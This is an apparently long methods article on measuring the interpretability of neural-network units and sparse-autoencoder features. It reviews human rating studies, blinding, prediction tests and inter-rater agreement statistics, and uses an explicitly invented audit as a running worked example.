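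A few months later, Google DeepMind's *Jumping Ahead* (2024) compared three SAE designs in a similar study. The new design, JumpReLU, sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns for that feature. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, making 405 ratings, or 135 for each design. They saw examples from the whole range of activations and decided whether the feature was "mostly monosemantic", whereas the earlier study had asked about an explanation "in particular" for the highest activations. The three designs got similar ratings. With only 135 ratings each, though, two designs whose true shares of monosemantic features were near 50% would have to differ by about 12 percentage points before the difference could be distinguished from chance.

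Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, compared SAE features with those of a transcoder. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP and learns to imitate its output using many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers shuffled 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, judged whether each was interpretable from its top-activating examples, and checked the sources only after judging all 100. They also noted which interpretable features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

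| Verdict | Transcoder features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable, and depends on context | 35 | 22 |
| Interpretable, but responds to a single token in any context | 6 | 16 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

The overall results are close, with 41 interpretable transcoder features (82%) and 38 interpretable SAE features (76%). If single-token features don't count as interpretable, the figures are 70% and 44%. A feature that responds only to one token is perfectly understandable, and a network may need such features, so it is reasonable to pass them. But we learn little from the description beyond what we could have learned by reading the text, and an overall percentage counts it the same as a description of something more abstract.

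### What has changed since 2024

Human raters now produce fewer of the main numbers that papers report. This change was already visible in 2024, when Templeton and colleagues inspected random neurons and features only briefly by hand and used Claude 3 Opus to compare them quantitatively.

One reason is the time and money that human rating takes. At two minutes per pole, one person would need about 27 hours to rate both poles of the 400 neurons in the invented audit. Rating the whole network would take more than 21,000 hours, or over ten years of full-time work. Better study design can make human judgement much cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a large crowdsourced study of explanations for neurons in image models that cost $720, against an estimated $108,000 without its methods. But a language model is still more convenient, and it can rate thousands of units overnight.

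In several recent studies, people check an automatic score instead of supplying the result:

- For *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), three annotators compared two sets of 16 images, each set showing what activated one unit most, and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The researchers used the majority choice to test their own score. A comparison like this is easier than a yes-or-no verdict, but it can only rank units, since the better of two units may still be incomprehensible.
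- For *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated a language model's task on 30 features, and the researchers used the match to justify relying on the model for the rest.
- For *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated 40 features on five-point scales, with 4 as the pass mark. They could see neither the system's scores nor each other's. The researchers had chosen features with low, middle and high scores on purpose, which is a good way to test a score but makes the percentage that passed useless as an estimate for all features.

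Organisers have changed what they hide from raters as the likely source of bias has changed. In the SoLU study, they hid which model each unit came from, because raters might have favoured their own model. *From Input to Output* hid the machine's score so that raters wouldn't follow it. For *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), the authors themselves rated features from 0 to 1 for interpretability and complexity, without seeing a metric they had calculated for each feature.

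Some researchers have used AI models instead of people as blinded raters. For *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models rated 75 features, 25 from each of three SAEs, under anonymous labels from F01 to F75. The AI agents that judged the Tamil model's neurons, described earlier, were also blinded. For *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models used the same rubric to rate images that three methods had generated for 100 random features, with the names of the methods hidden. All of the raters gave the paper's new method the highest scores.

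Some papers still report informal inspection alongside automatic scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which introduces a language model that keeps only a few neurons active at a time, reports that a manual check of 20 random neurons found a specific concept for every one. The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero for 20 out of 20, which is wrong, because if only 86% of the model's neurons had a specific concept, all 20 would still pass about one time in 20. The result is also hard to interpret unless the same people judge neurons from an ordinary model as well, without knowing which model each neuron came from.

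In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) still call human evaluation the gold standard and argue that language models are valid judges only if their judgments correlate strongly with people's. If so, the small human studies matter more than their size suggests, because their errors carry over to every automatic score that researchers have checked against them.

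### What blinding cannot prevent

Raters may recognise a unit's source from its activations. SAE features are usually inactive on most tokens and never negative, while neurons in many models are active much more often and can be positive or negative. In Bricken and colleagues' study, the typical neuron was uninterpretable and the typical feature was clear, so a rater could probably have begun to guess which was which after a few dozen units. The difference was so large that guessing is unlikely to explain all of it, but guessing might have exaggerated it. Raters would find it harder to tell two kinds of SAE apart.

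An organiser can reduce this problem by matching units on their visible properties. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* used the same mix of rare and common features in all three groups. An organiser can also ask raters to guess the source of each unit. If they do no better than chance, the blinding has worked. Mistakes in running a study can also give raters information about where units came from. In the Gated study, a bug led raters to judge the features from Gemma's attention layers separately, so they knew where in the model those features came from, although this did not reveal which kind of SAE had produced them.

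The raters are also often the authors, as in the SoLU, 2023 and transcoder studies. Anthropic's public summary of the 2023 work mentions "a blinded human evaluator" but omits that the evaluator was one of the authors. Blinding stops an author from favouring one source, but not from being generous to every unit. It therefore protects a comparison between sources much better than the percentage of units counted as understood. If a generous rater passes an extra 15 units in 100 from each source, the difference between the sources stays the same, but both percentages are 15 percentage points too high.

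Hiring outsiders doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone who has never seen base64 will probably rate a base64 feature as uninterpretable when an expert would recognise it at once. *Sparse Feature Circuits* acknowledges that the choice of annotators "certainly influenced" its results, and suggests that a truly random sample of people would have varied more. It may be best to use experts who had no part in the work, though they are hard to find in a small field.

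Time limits favour simple units. A rater can spot a neuron for the word "apple" in seconds, but needs longer to recognise one that responds to numbers only when they count people, which Elhage and colleagues found in a middle layer. They suggest this as one possible reason for the weak result in their 64-layer model, whose neurons seemed to them to represent more sophisticated concepts. Another possibility is that SoLU works less well in deep models. Giving raters ten minutes for a random subset of the neurons would help distinguish the two explanations. If the first is right, a falling percentage in larger models could be partly due to the time limit.

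More time also has a drawback, because people often see patterns that aren't there. In the BERT study described in the previous section, at least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 52% of the sets of random sentences. The 80% rule is another source of error, because a neuron passes if 16 of the 20 strong activations a rater sees are about music, even if the other four are all about tax law. The SoLU raters also saw only text that activated the neuron, so they couldn't notice text about music that didn't. A neuron that responds only to reviews of jazz albums could therefore pass as a neuron for music.

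For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the paper's authors together inspected 30 random live features from each SAE, including examples from lower activation ranges, and set a fairly high bar for passing a feature. They still expected that they had passed some polysemantic features through overconfidence and missed some abstract ones that their display did not make obvious. Hiding the source of each feature would not have prevented either kind of mistake. Control units, which have known answers, can show how often raters make these mistakes.

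### Clearer neurons can hide other features

Even accurate ratings can mislead if the network does some of its computation in a form the raters never see. Elhage and colleagues raised this possibility about their own model because of how SoLU works.

SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax, a positive share that is largest for the largest value in the layer. The shares add up to 1. In symbols, SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x). The paper gives these examples for a layer of four neurons:

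- (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (4, 0, 0, 0)
- (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0)
- (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

A concept with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a concept spread thinly over many neurons shrinks. Training should therefore push the model to give concepts their own neurons. But this made the model perform only as well as an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller, as one would expect if ordinary models benefit from spreading concepts over many neurons.

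The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, but this also undoes part of SoLU's effect. Softmax shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to quarters by dividing every value in the layer by the same total, and LayerNorm cancels any division that applies equally to all the values. A concept spread over many neurons can therefore have small activations just after SoLU and larger ones after the LayerNorm. The raters saw the activations from before the LayerNorm.

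To look for such concepts, one of the researchers took a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm. This is weaker evidence than the blinded ratings, because it was an informal test of one neuron and he knew which side of the LayerNorm each example came from. But it fits the pattern of lost and recovered performance, and the researchers had the same impression from a variety of other neurons.

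The rise from 35% to 60% may therefore be real and still overstate how much better people understand the SoLU models. Some concepts became easier to see because they got their own neurons, while others may have become harder to find than in an ordinary model. Elhage and colleagues warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly think they understood all the features. They still considered SoLU an improvement, since it let them understand many neurons in the early layers, where they had previously made almost no progress. That is a good reason to use SoLU for exploring a model, but a weaker reason to trust the percentage, because the units that raters judge can differ from the computation that the network performs. Bricken and colleagues later gave up on redesigning models in this way, after finding that neurons could have several meanings even in models trained to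 have only one neuron active at a time.

### Ratings in the invented audit

In the invented audit, 290 of the 400 neurons made sense when raters saw both strong and random activations. The raters passed a neuron if they could offer a plausible description for at least one pole. The auditor now gives them a stricter procedure. The raters see the neurons in random order, mixed with control units, and without the layer number. For each pole, they have two minutes to decide whether one description covers at least 80% of the 20 excerpts, and they answer "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Ten of the excerpts show the strongest activations and ten are random, so a description must fit at least six of the random ones to reach 80%.

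The auditor decides beforehand that a neuron needs a "Yes" for at least one pole to count as understood. Suppose the two raters give identical answers, an assumption that a later section drops. Of the 290 neurons, 250 get a "Yes" and 40 get nothing better than a "Maybe". The understood share falls from 72.5% to 62.5% (plus or minus 4.7 points), which is about 200,000 neurons in the whole network. Counting "Maybe" as a pass would have kept the share at 72.5%.

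The auditor also records that 70 of the 250 neurons respond to a single token in any context. These still count as understood, but the report lists them separately to show that the descriptions of the other 180, or 45% of the sample, involve more than spotting one token.

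## Testing people's predictions instead of asking their opinion

People can say that a unit makes sense to them without knowing what activates it, so a prediction test checks what they have learned. They study examples of inputs that activate the unit, then predict how it will respond to an input they haven't seen. Researchers compare these predictions with the network's real activations. Someone who sees a pattern that isn't there will usually predict badly, even if they feel sure of it. Researchers have developed these tests mostly on image models, since people can take in a dozen pictures at a glance.

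### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test on channels in InceptionV1. A channel is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at every position in an image. In the main version of the task, one side of the screen showed nine images that activated a channel strongly, and the other side showed nine that activated it least. Two new images appeared in the middle, one from each extreme, and participants chose the one they expected to activate the channel strongly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

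Participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs, 82% when they were synthetic images generated to activate the unit as much as possible, and close to 50% when there were no examples. People who knew this kind of network did no better than lay people, though expertise probably matters more for text. Scores were only slightly higher for units that had looked especially interpretable in earlier work than for randomly chosen ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

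The researchers made the task as easy as they could because they wanted an upper limit on how much the examples help. They said that participants often surprised them by finding the right image, and that they couldn't explain how the participants did it.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the task to nine models. They chose 84 units at random from each model and tested about 30 people on each unit. With photographs as examples, accuracy was about 80% for all nine models, and most of the differences between them could have been chance. None of the newer models beat InceptionV1, then almost a decade old, although the largest had 13 times as many parameters and some had been trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

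They then made the task slightly harder for two of the models. The examples stayed the same, but the new images came from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, with a similar change at the bottom. Accuracy fell sharply, and units that had been easy did not reliably stay easy. The 80% accuracy therefore only measures how well people can tell apart a unit's most extreme inputs. Rating studies that use top-activating examples have the same limitation.

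### Answering by elimination

Participants can also use the least-activating images as a shortcut. If several of them show corn and one of the two new images shows corn too, a participant can reject it and choose the other without any idea of what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tried to prevent this by choosing least-activating images with the same kinds of subject as the most-activating ones. Accuracy on the neurons of ResNet-50, a widely used image model, was 76.2% with this matching and 78.8% without it. After looking through the trials, however, the researchers judged that the matching had only partly worked.

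Two years later, several of the same researchers measured the shortcut directly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the original task on two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the most-activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking (25,000th out of 50,000). These images carry almost no information about what the unit responds to, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials).

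| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain from informative examples | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Gain as a share of the largest possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Zimmermann and colleagues put ResNet-50 three points ahead of ViT-B/32, but subtracting each model's own baseline puts ViT-B/32 ahead by 3.4 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, recommends the same kind of subtraction in general, defining the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it.

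The baselines clearly differ, since the 6.4-point gap has a margin of error of about three points. The reversed ranking is less certain. If the published scores are accurate to within about two points, as the baselines are, the 3.4-point lead has a margin of error of about four points.

Subtraction also puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, because a model with a baseline of 60% can gain at most 40 points. Suppose that participants recognise the pattern in some trials and always answer those correctly, and that in the rest they fall back on elimination and do as well as the baseline. The share of trials in which they recognise the pattern is then

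(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This is the last row of the table, and it makes the two models nearly equal. The control experiment is good evidence that raw accuracies on this task aren't comparable between models, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

### Clicking on the feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two tasks in which people can't find the right answer by ruling out a wrong one. They compared six vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were supervised models, which learn from images that people have labelled. The other four, all the same size as ViT-B, were foundation models, which learn from large collections without such labels and serve as a base for many applications. DINOv2 and DINOv3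 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

The units were SAE features from the end of each model. The researchers took 559 varied images and, for each image, chose the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction, leaving out any feature that was active on more than a tenth of all patches. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. The results therefore describe features that the models rely on to classify images, not a random sample of the SAE's features.

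For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where in each photograph it was active. In the click task, they then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. The score depends on how active the feature was at that point. Let p be the share of the photograph that is less active than the clicked point, and m the share that is less active than the photograph's average. Then

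score = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click on a point with average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the most active point scores 1. If a feature is active in one small area, so that 80% of the photograph is below average, a click on a point more active than 90% of the photograph scores 0.75. If the feature is spread out and only half of the photograph is below average, a click at the same percentile scores 0.9.

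Random clicks don't always average 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. The expected score for random clicks is 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.5 for the spread-out feature but 0.35 for the small one. People who don't understand a feature probably don't click at random anyway, since the main object in the photograph is an obvious guess. Showing people uninformative examples, as in the control experiment, would be a good way to find the real baseline for clicking.

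Other trials used a description task. Participants saw the same kind of examples, wrote a short description of the feature, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A program scored each description's plausibility by comparing it with the active parts of the feature's nine most-activating photographs. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, compared with an average of 0.19 when descriptions were paired with images from a different feature. A second program measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The description task is not quite a prediction test, because a description can fit the strongest examples and still fail on new images.

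About 440 people took part, and the researchers analysed 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the attention checks. The table gives the median click score, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the results of the description task.

| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
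| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on the three measures of understanding. The size of the gap in the click task depends partly on how the researchers drew the heatmaps, which are estimates. When they rescored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed well behind. The plausibility result is more robust because the two supervised models came first with all seven scoring programs the researchers tried.

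People's confidence did not match their accuracy. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last in the click task and in the similarity of descriptions, and second to last in plausibility. A study that asked only how well people thought they understood each model's features would have ranked DINOv2 first. This is perhaps the best reason to add a prediction test to a rating study, since blinding does not correct a false sense of understanding.

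Models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas tended to get the highest click scores (rank correlation 0.91). The scoring formula can't explain this, because it makes high scores harder to get for such features.

Six models are too few to support Colin and colleagues' other conclusion, that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs. Their rank correlation between click score and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, was −0.48, which is not statistically significant. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found a similar rank correlation, −0.59, across 835 models in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. They had a program take the two-choice test in place of people and compared the program's accuracy on it with the models' accuracy on ImageNet.

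### Turning an average into a share

An average score on these tests, like an average rating in the previous section, doesn't measure the understood share. People would average 80% in the two-choice task if they were right 80% of the time on every unit, or if they were always right on 60% of the units and guessed on the other 40%. The understood share could be anywhere from 0% to 100% in the first case, depending on the pass mark, but would be 60% in the second.

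The automated study suggests that some models resemble the second case. In the models whose units varied most, one group of units scored just above 50% and another scored about as well as units in other models. The differences between models' averages came mostly from how many units were nearly incomprehensible. (The program also scored above 50% on an untrained network, a kind of control that a later section discusses.)

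To calculate the share of units that people understand, a researcher has to set a pass mark for each unit and collect enough answers to apply it. If 30 people answer for a unit and the baseline is 50%, at least 20 of them have to be right, because guessing would produce that many right answers or more less than 5% of the time. With the 60% baseline that Colin and colleagues found for ResNet-50, the number rises to 23. Reaching this mark shows only that people learned something from the examples. A researcher who wants to call a unit understood would probably require a higher mark, such as 27 out of 30, but no calculation can determine exactly how much higher it should be.

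The best way to measure a model's average score is a poor way to measure the share of its features that pass. In a pilot, Colin and colleagues found that testing more units made the average more stable than collecting repeated answers about a few. They therefore collected few answers per feature, usually too few to tell whether that feature passed. Testing only a sample of units keeps the cost of repeated answers down. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. At that rate, 30 answers for each of 400 units would cost about $1,500.

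The time participants need rises quickly as the predictions become more detailed. For *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants predicted whether a feature's activation would be low, medium or high on parts of an image. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for two features, one for tree branches and one for bodies of water. The researchers also removed responses from people whose explanations of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". This may be reasonable when checking an automatic score, but in an audit such responses are evidence that the features are hard to understand.

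### Prediction tests for language models

The first prediction tests for text used lists of words. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and researchers wanted to know whether each position had a meaning. In a word intrusion test, people see several words that score high in one position and one that scores low, and try to pick out the low-scoring word. For *SPINE* (2017), three annotators each did this for 300 of an embedding's 1,000 positions. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) objects that the test gives only a yes-or-no answer for each position, not a degree of interpretability. Yes-or-no answers make it easy to calculate the share of positions that people understand, although a person can easily get a single question right by luck.

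Paulo and Belrose adapted the test to SAE features in SmolLM2, a small language model. Each question consists of five short texts with some tokens highlighted. In four, the highlighted tokens activate the feature. The fifth, the intruder, doesn't activate the feature, and its highlighted tokens are random. The four activating texts come from the same randomly chosen tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones. Participants don't have to put the pattern into words, which suits Paulo and Belrose's view that people can understand a feature intuitively without being able to describe it briefly.

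People found the intruder 65% of the time on average over 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. When the texts came from the strongest activations, they found it 78% of the time. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The share of features that count as understood is therefore about 33% if the pass mark is 80%, and about 86% if it is 30%.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a small study in which the researchers took the test themselves. Most features got only 10 to 20 questions, so a score near 80% could easily be off by 20 points. People may also be able to pass the test without understanding the feature, because random highlighting might look arbitrary next to highlighting that follows a rule, even to someone who can't tell what the rule is. Researchers could check this by taking the four activating texts from four different features,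 so that they have nothing in common, and seeing whether people still find the intruder more often than the 20% expected by chance.

The click task should also work for text, perhaps more easily than the two-choice task. A participant could read a new passage and mark the token where they expect the unit to be most active. The network computes an exact activation for every token, so the score wouldn't depend on an estimated heatmap. However, reading takes longer than looking at pictures, and a short excerpt can leave out the context that a unit responds to. These tests also cover only what activates a unit, not its effect on the output.

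### A prediction test in the invented audit

In the invented audit, the raters answered "Yes" for 250 of the 400 neurons. The auditor recruits new people to test those 250, with 20 questions per neuron and a different person for each question. Each person sees excerpts that activate the neuron's readable pole and excerpts on similar topics that don't. They then choose which of two new excerpts activates it. The activating excerpt comes from a random point in the pole's range, and the other is on a similar topic, which makes it harder to find the answer by elimination. In a trial run with uninformative examples, people choose correctly 55% of the time, which serves as the baseline.

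The auditor decides beforehand that a neuron passes if at least 16 of the 20 answers are right. At baseline accuracy, a neuron would pass by luck about 2% of the time. If 210 of the 250 neurons pass, the understood share falls from 62.5% to 52.5% (plus or minus 4.9 points), or about 168,000 neurons in the whole network.

With only 20 questions, a borderline neuron, one that people would predict correctly 80% of the time in the long run, would still fail the test about 37% of the time. The auditor also hasn't tested the 150 neurons that didn't get a "Yes", and people might be able to predict some of those without being able to describe them.

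## Checking whether raters agree

The two raters in the invented audit have so far given identical answers, which real raters rarely do. When raters disagree, the understood share depends on whose answers the auditor counts. In the SoLU study, for example, one rater passed half as many of the ordinary models' neurons as each of the other two.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* contains a more extreme case. Six raters scored how clearly each set of four generated images shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. For one of the three image-generation methods, one rater averaged 2.77 over 100 features and another averaged 1.02. If the pass mark were 3, the first would have passed at least 39 features and the second at most one. Both saw the same images and used the same written scale, so the difference came entirely from the raters.

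### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the percentage of units on which two raters give the same verdict. It includes agreement by chance, which can be large. Two raters who each passed 90% of units at random would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa subtracts this luck. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give the formula as

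κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says "yes". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for anything worse.

In the invented audit, suppose for now that "Maybe" counts as "yes". Each rater passes 290 of the 400 neurons, or 72.5%, but no longer the same 290. They both pass 260 and both fail 80. They disagree on the other 60, each passing 30 that the other fails. Raw agreement is 340 of 400, or 85%. Chance agreement is 0.725² + 0.275², or about 0.60, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.62.

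Now suppose the same raters audit an easier network, where both say yes to 330 neurons, both say no to 10, and they disagree on 60, with each rater again saying yes to half of those.

| | The audit | The easier network |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 260 | 330 |
| Both say no | 80 | 10 |
| They disagree | 60 | 60 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 60% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.17 |
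| Agreement on "yes" | 90% | 92% |
| Agreement on "no" | 73% | 25% |

Kappa is lower for the easier network because raters who label most neurons as understood will often agree by chance. In the audit, raters would disagree on 40% of neurons by chance, and they actually disagree on 15%. In the easier network, they would disagree on only 18% by chance, so 15% is only slightly better.

Statisticians call this a paradox. Shankar and Bangdiwala give an example in which raters agree on 90 cases out of 100 but kappa is −0.05, because they never both say no. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the problem tends to appear once one answer accounts for more than 60% of cases, which would include most of the understood shares in the invented audit. It recommends AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala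 devised. From the first network in the table to the second, AC1 rises from 0.75 to 0.82 and B rises from 0.77 to 0.83, while kappa falls sharply.

We think kappa's low value is informative here, because it reflects a problem that a high AC1 would hide. When one rater judges a neuron in the easier network not understandable, the other agrees only a quarter of the time. The ratings therefore show that about 90% of the neurons seem understandable to each rater, but not which neurons are the exceptions. That is enough for someone who wants only the percentage, but not for someone who wants a list of the neurons nobody understands.

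Kappa is also odd in that, for the same raw agreement, it can be higher when raters differ more in strictness. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, raw agreement is 60%. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater says yes to 60% of cases and the other to 70%, but 0.26 when they say yes to 60% and 30%. Kappa is higher in the second example because the raters would agree less often by chance.

For these reasons, an auditor should publish the counts behind kappa: both yes, both no, and each kind of disagreement. Readers can calculate any of these statistics from the four counts, as well as each rater's own pass rate. The agreement on "yes" and on "no" is also worth stating separately. (Agreement on "no" is the share of all "no" verdicts that the other rater matched, so 20 of 80 in the easier network.)

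Verbal labels for kappa are less useful. A common scale by Landis and Koch labels values from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial", but *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* points out that they called their cut-offs arbitrary. On McHugh's stricter scale, described in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, the audit's 0.62 is only "moderate". Neither scale suits AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing AC1 values with kappa values.

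### More than two answers or two raters

The audit's raters actually had three answers to choose from. Ordinary kappa treats "Yes" against "Maybe" as just as bad a disagreement as "Yes" against "No". Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. The formula is

weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

where each disagreement is multiplied by a weight. The usual quadratic weights grow with the square of the distance, so a disagreement of one step counts a quarter as much as one of two steps.

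Suppose the 400 pairs of answers are as follows:

- both "Yes": 230
- both "Maybe": 10
- both "No": 80
- "Yes" and "Maybe": 20
- "Maybe" and "No": 40
- "Yes" and "No": 20

Ordinary kappa for the three answers is 0.62, and quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.77. The weighted figure is higher because the raters were only one step apart in 60 of their 80 disagreements. Weighted kappa suits ordered answers such as these, but not labels without an order. It can overstate agreement if answers one step apart fall on opposite sides of the pass mark.

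Researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha when there are more than two raters or some ratings are missing. An auditor would need it if, say, five people each rated a different half of the sample. *CWF* (2026), a study of popular science writing, defines alpha as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that Krippendorff advised against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67.

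Like kappa, alpha can be low despite strong agreement when nearly all verdicts are alike. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four people rated how far chatbots recognised a user's delusions. Alpha reached 0.84 for one chatbot but was slightly negative for four others, even though the raters agreed most on those four, almost always placing them at the lowest stage. A rigid cut-off of 0.67 would have rejected those ratings.

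### Agreeing on what a unit means

Two raters can both answer "Yes" for a neuron when one thinks it responds to legal contracts and the other thinks it responds to the word "shall". Kappa counts this as agreement, and the neuron is included in the understood share, even though at least one rater has probably misunderstood it.

*From Input to Output*, a September 2026 study, measured both kinds of agreement. Its two blinded researchers rated how plausible the system's account of each of 40 features was. They also chose a label for the relation between what activates the feature and what it promotes in the output:

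- **Equivalent:** the two have the same meaning, as when a feature responds to construction materials and promotes words such as "mortar" and "limestone".
- **Shift:** they have different but connected meanings, as when a feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations.
- **Break:** the researchers can find no connection, as when a feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

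The raters agreed on 92.5% of the pass-or-fail decisions (kappa 0.826) but on only 70% of the relation labels (kappa 0.576). Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.841 for the original five-point ratings.

The study deliberately chose features with low, middle and high scores, so the verdicts were more varied than they might have been in a random sample. If 90% of the features had passed, the same 92.5% agreement would have given a kappa of only about 0.58. With 40 features, each kappa also has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so the gap between 0.826 and 0.576 could be partly chance.

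The two raters must have differed in how often they used the three relation labels, because 70% agreement could not have produced a kappa above 0.55 if their rates had been the same. This suggests that they had different ideas of what counts as, say, a Shift.

Researchers can also compare descriptions that raters write themselves, as Colin and colleagues did in their study of vision transformers. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* used a program to turn each rater's description into a list of numbers, then measured how widely the six descriptions of a feature were spread, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The average spread was 0.25 for the paper's own method and 0.26 and 0.29 for the other two. It's hard to tell whether 0.25 shows good agreement without comparing it with the spread for descriptions of unrelated features.

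### People compared with AI raters

An AI rater can replace a person only if it disagrees with people no more than they disagree with each other. Recent results are encouraging by this standard. In *From Input to Output*, the system's score led to the same pass-or-fail decision as one researcher on 95% of features and as the other on 92.5%. The two researchers also agreed with each other on 92.5%. The system's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.81 and 0.78, a little below the correlation of 0.87 between the two researchers.

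Paulo and Belrose gave the intruder test from the previous section to both people and language models. On 56 features, Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with a person's. On a set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. These last figures are rough because each feature had only three to five questions.

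The larger models mostly agreed more closely with one another than with the person. Claude's scores correlated at 0.91 with those of QwQ 32b and 0.88 with those of Llama 3.1 70b, but the person's correlated with theirs at only 0.78 and 0.77. The models may share ways of answering that people lack. The difference may also be noise, because the person answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature, while the models answered 100. Fewer questions make scores noisier, and noisier scores correlate less with everything. Giving the models only as many questions as the person had would help separate the two explanations.

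A high correlation also doesn't mean that two raters' scores would give the same understood share. If one rater always scores ten points lower than another, their correlation is perfect, but fewer units reach the pass mark on the lower rater's scores. Paulo and Belrose's human rater usually rated features as more interpretable than Claude did, so Claude's ratings would have given a lower share at most pass marks.

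Raw agreement can mislead in the opposite direction. For *C²R*, three people and GPT-5-mini predicted whether texts would activate a feature. Their predictions matched 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74, possibly because most features scored close to the maximum, so a few mismatched predictions were enough to change their order. The high agreement supports using GPT-5-mini to estimate an average score, but the correlation is more relevant to deciding which features pass.

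AI raters also disagree with one another. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, two language models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74. In *From Input to Output*, a second model repeated the automatic judging and made the same pass-or-fail decision as the first about the link between input and output for 80.4% of features. An auditor who uses AI raters therefore needs at least two, as with human raters, and a person to check a random part of the sample.

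### Pooling many cheap ratings

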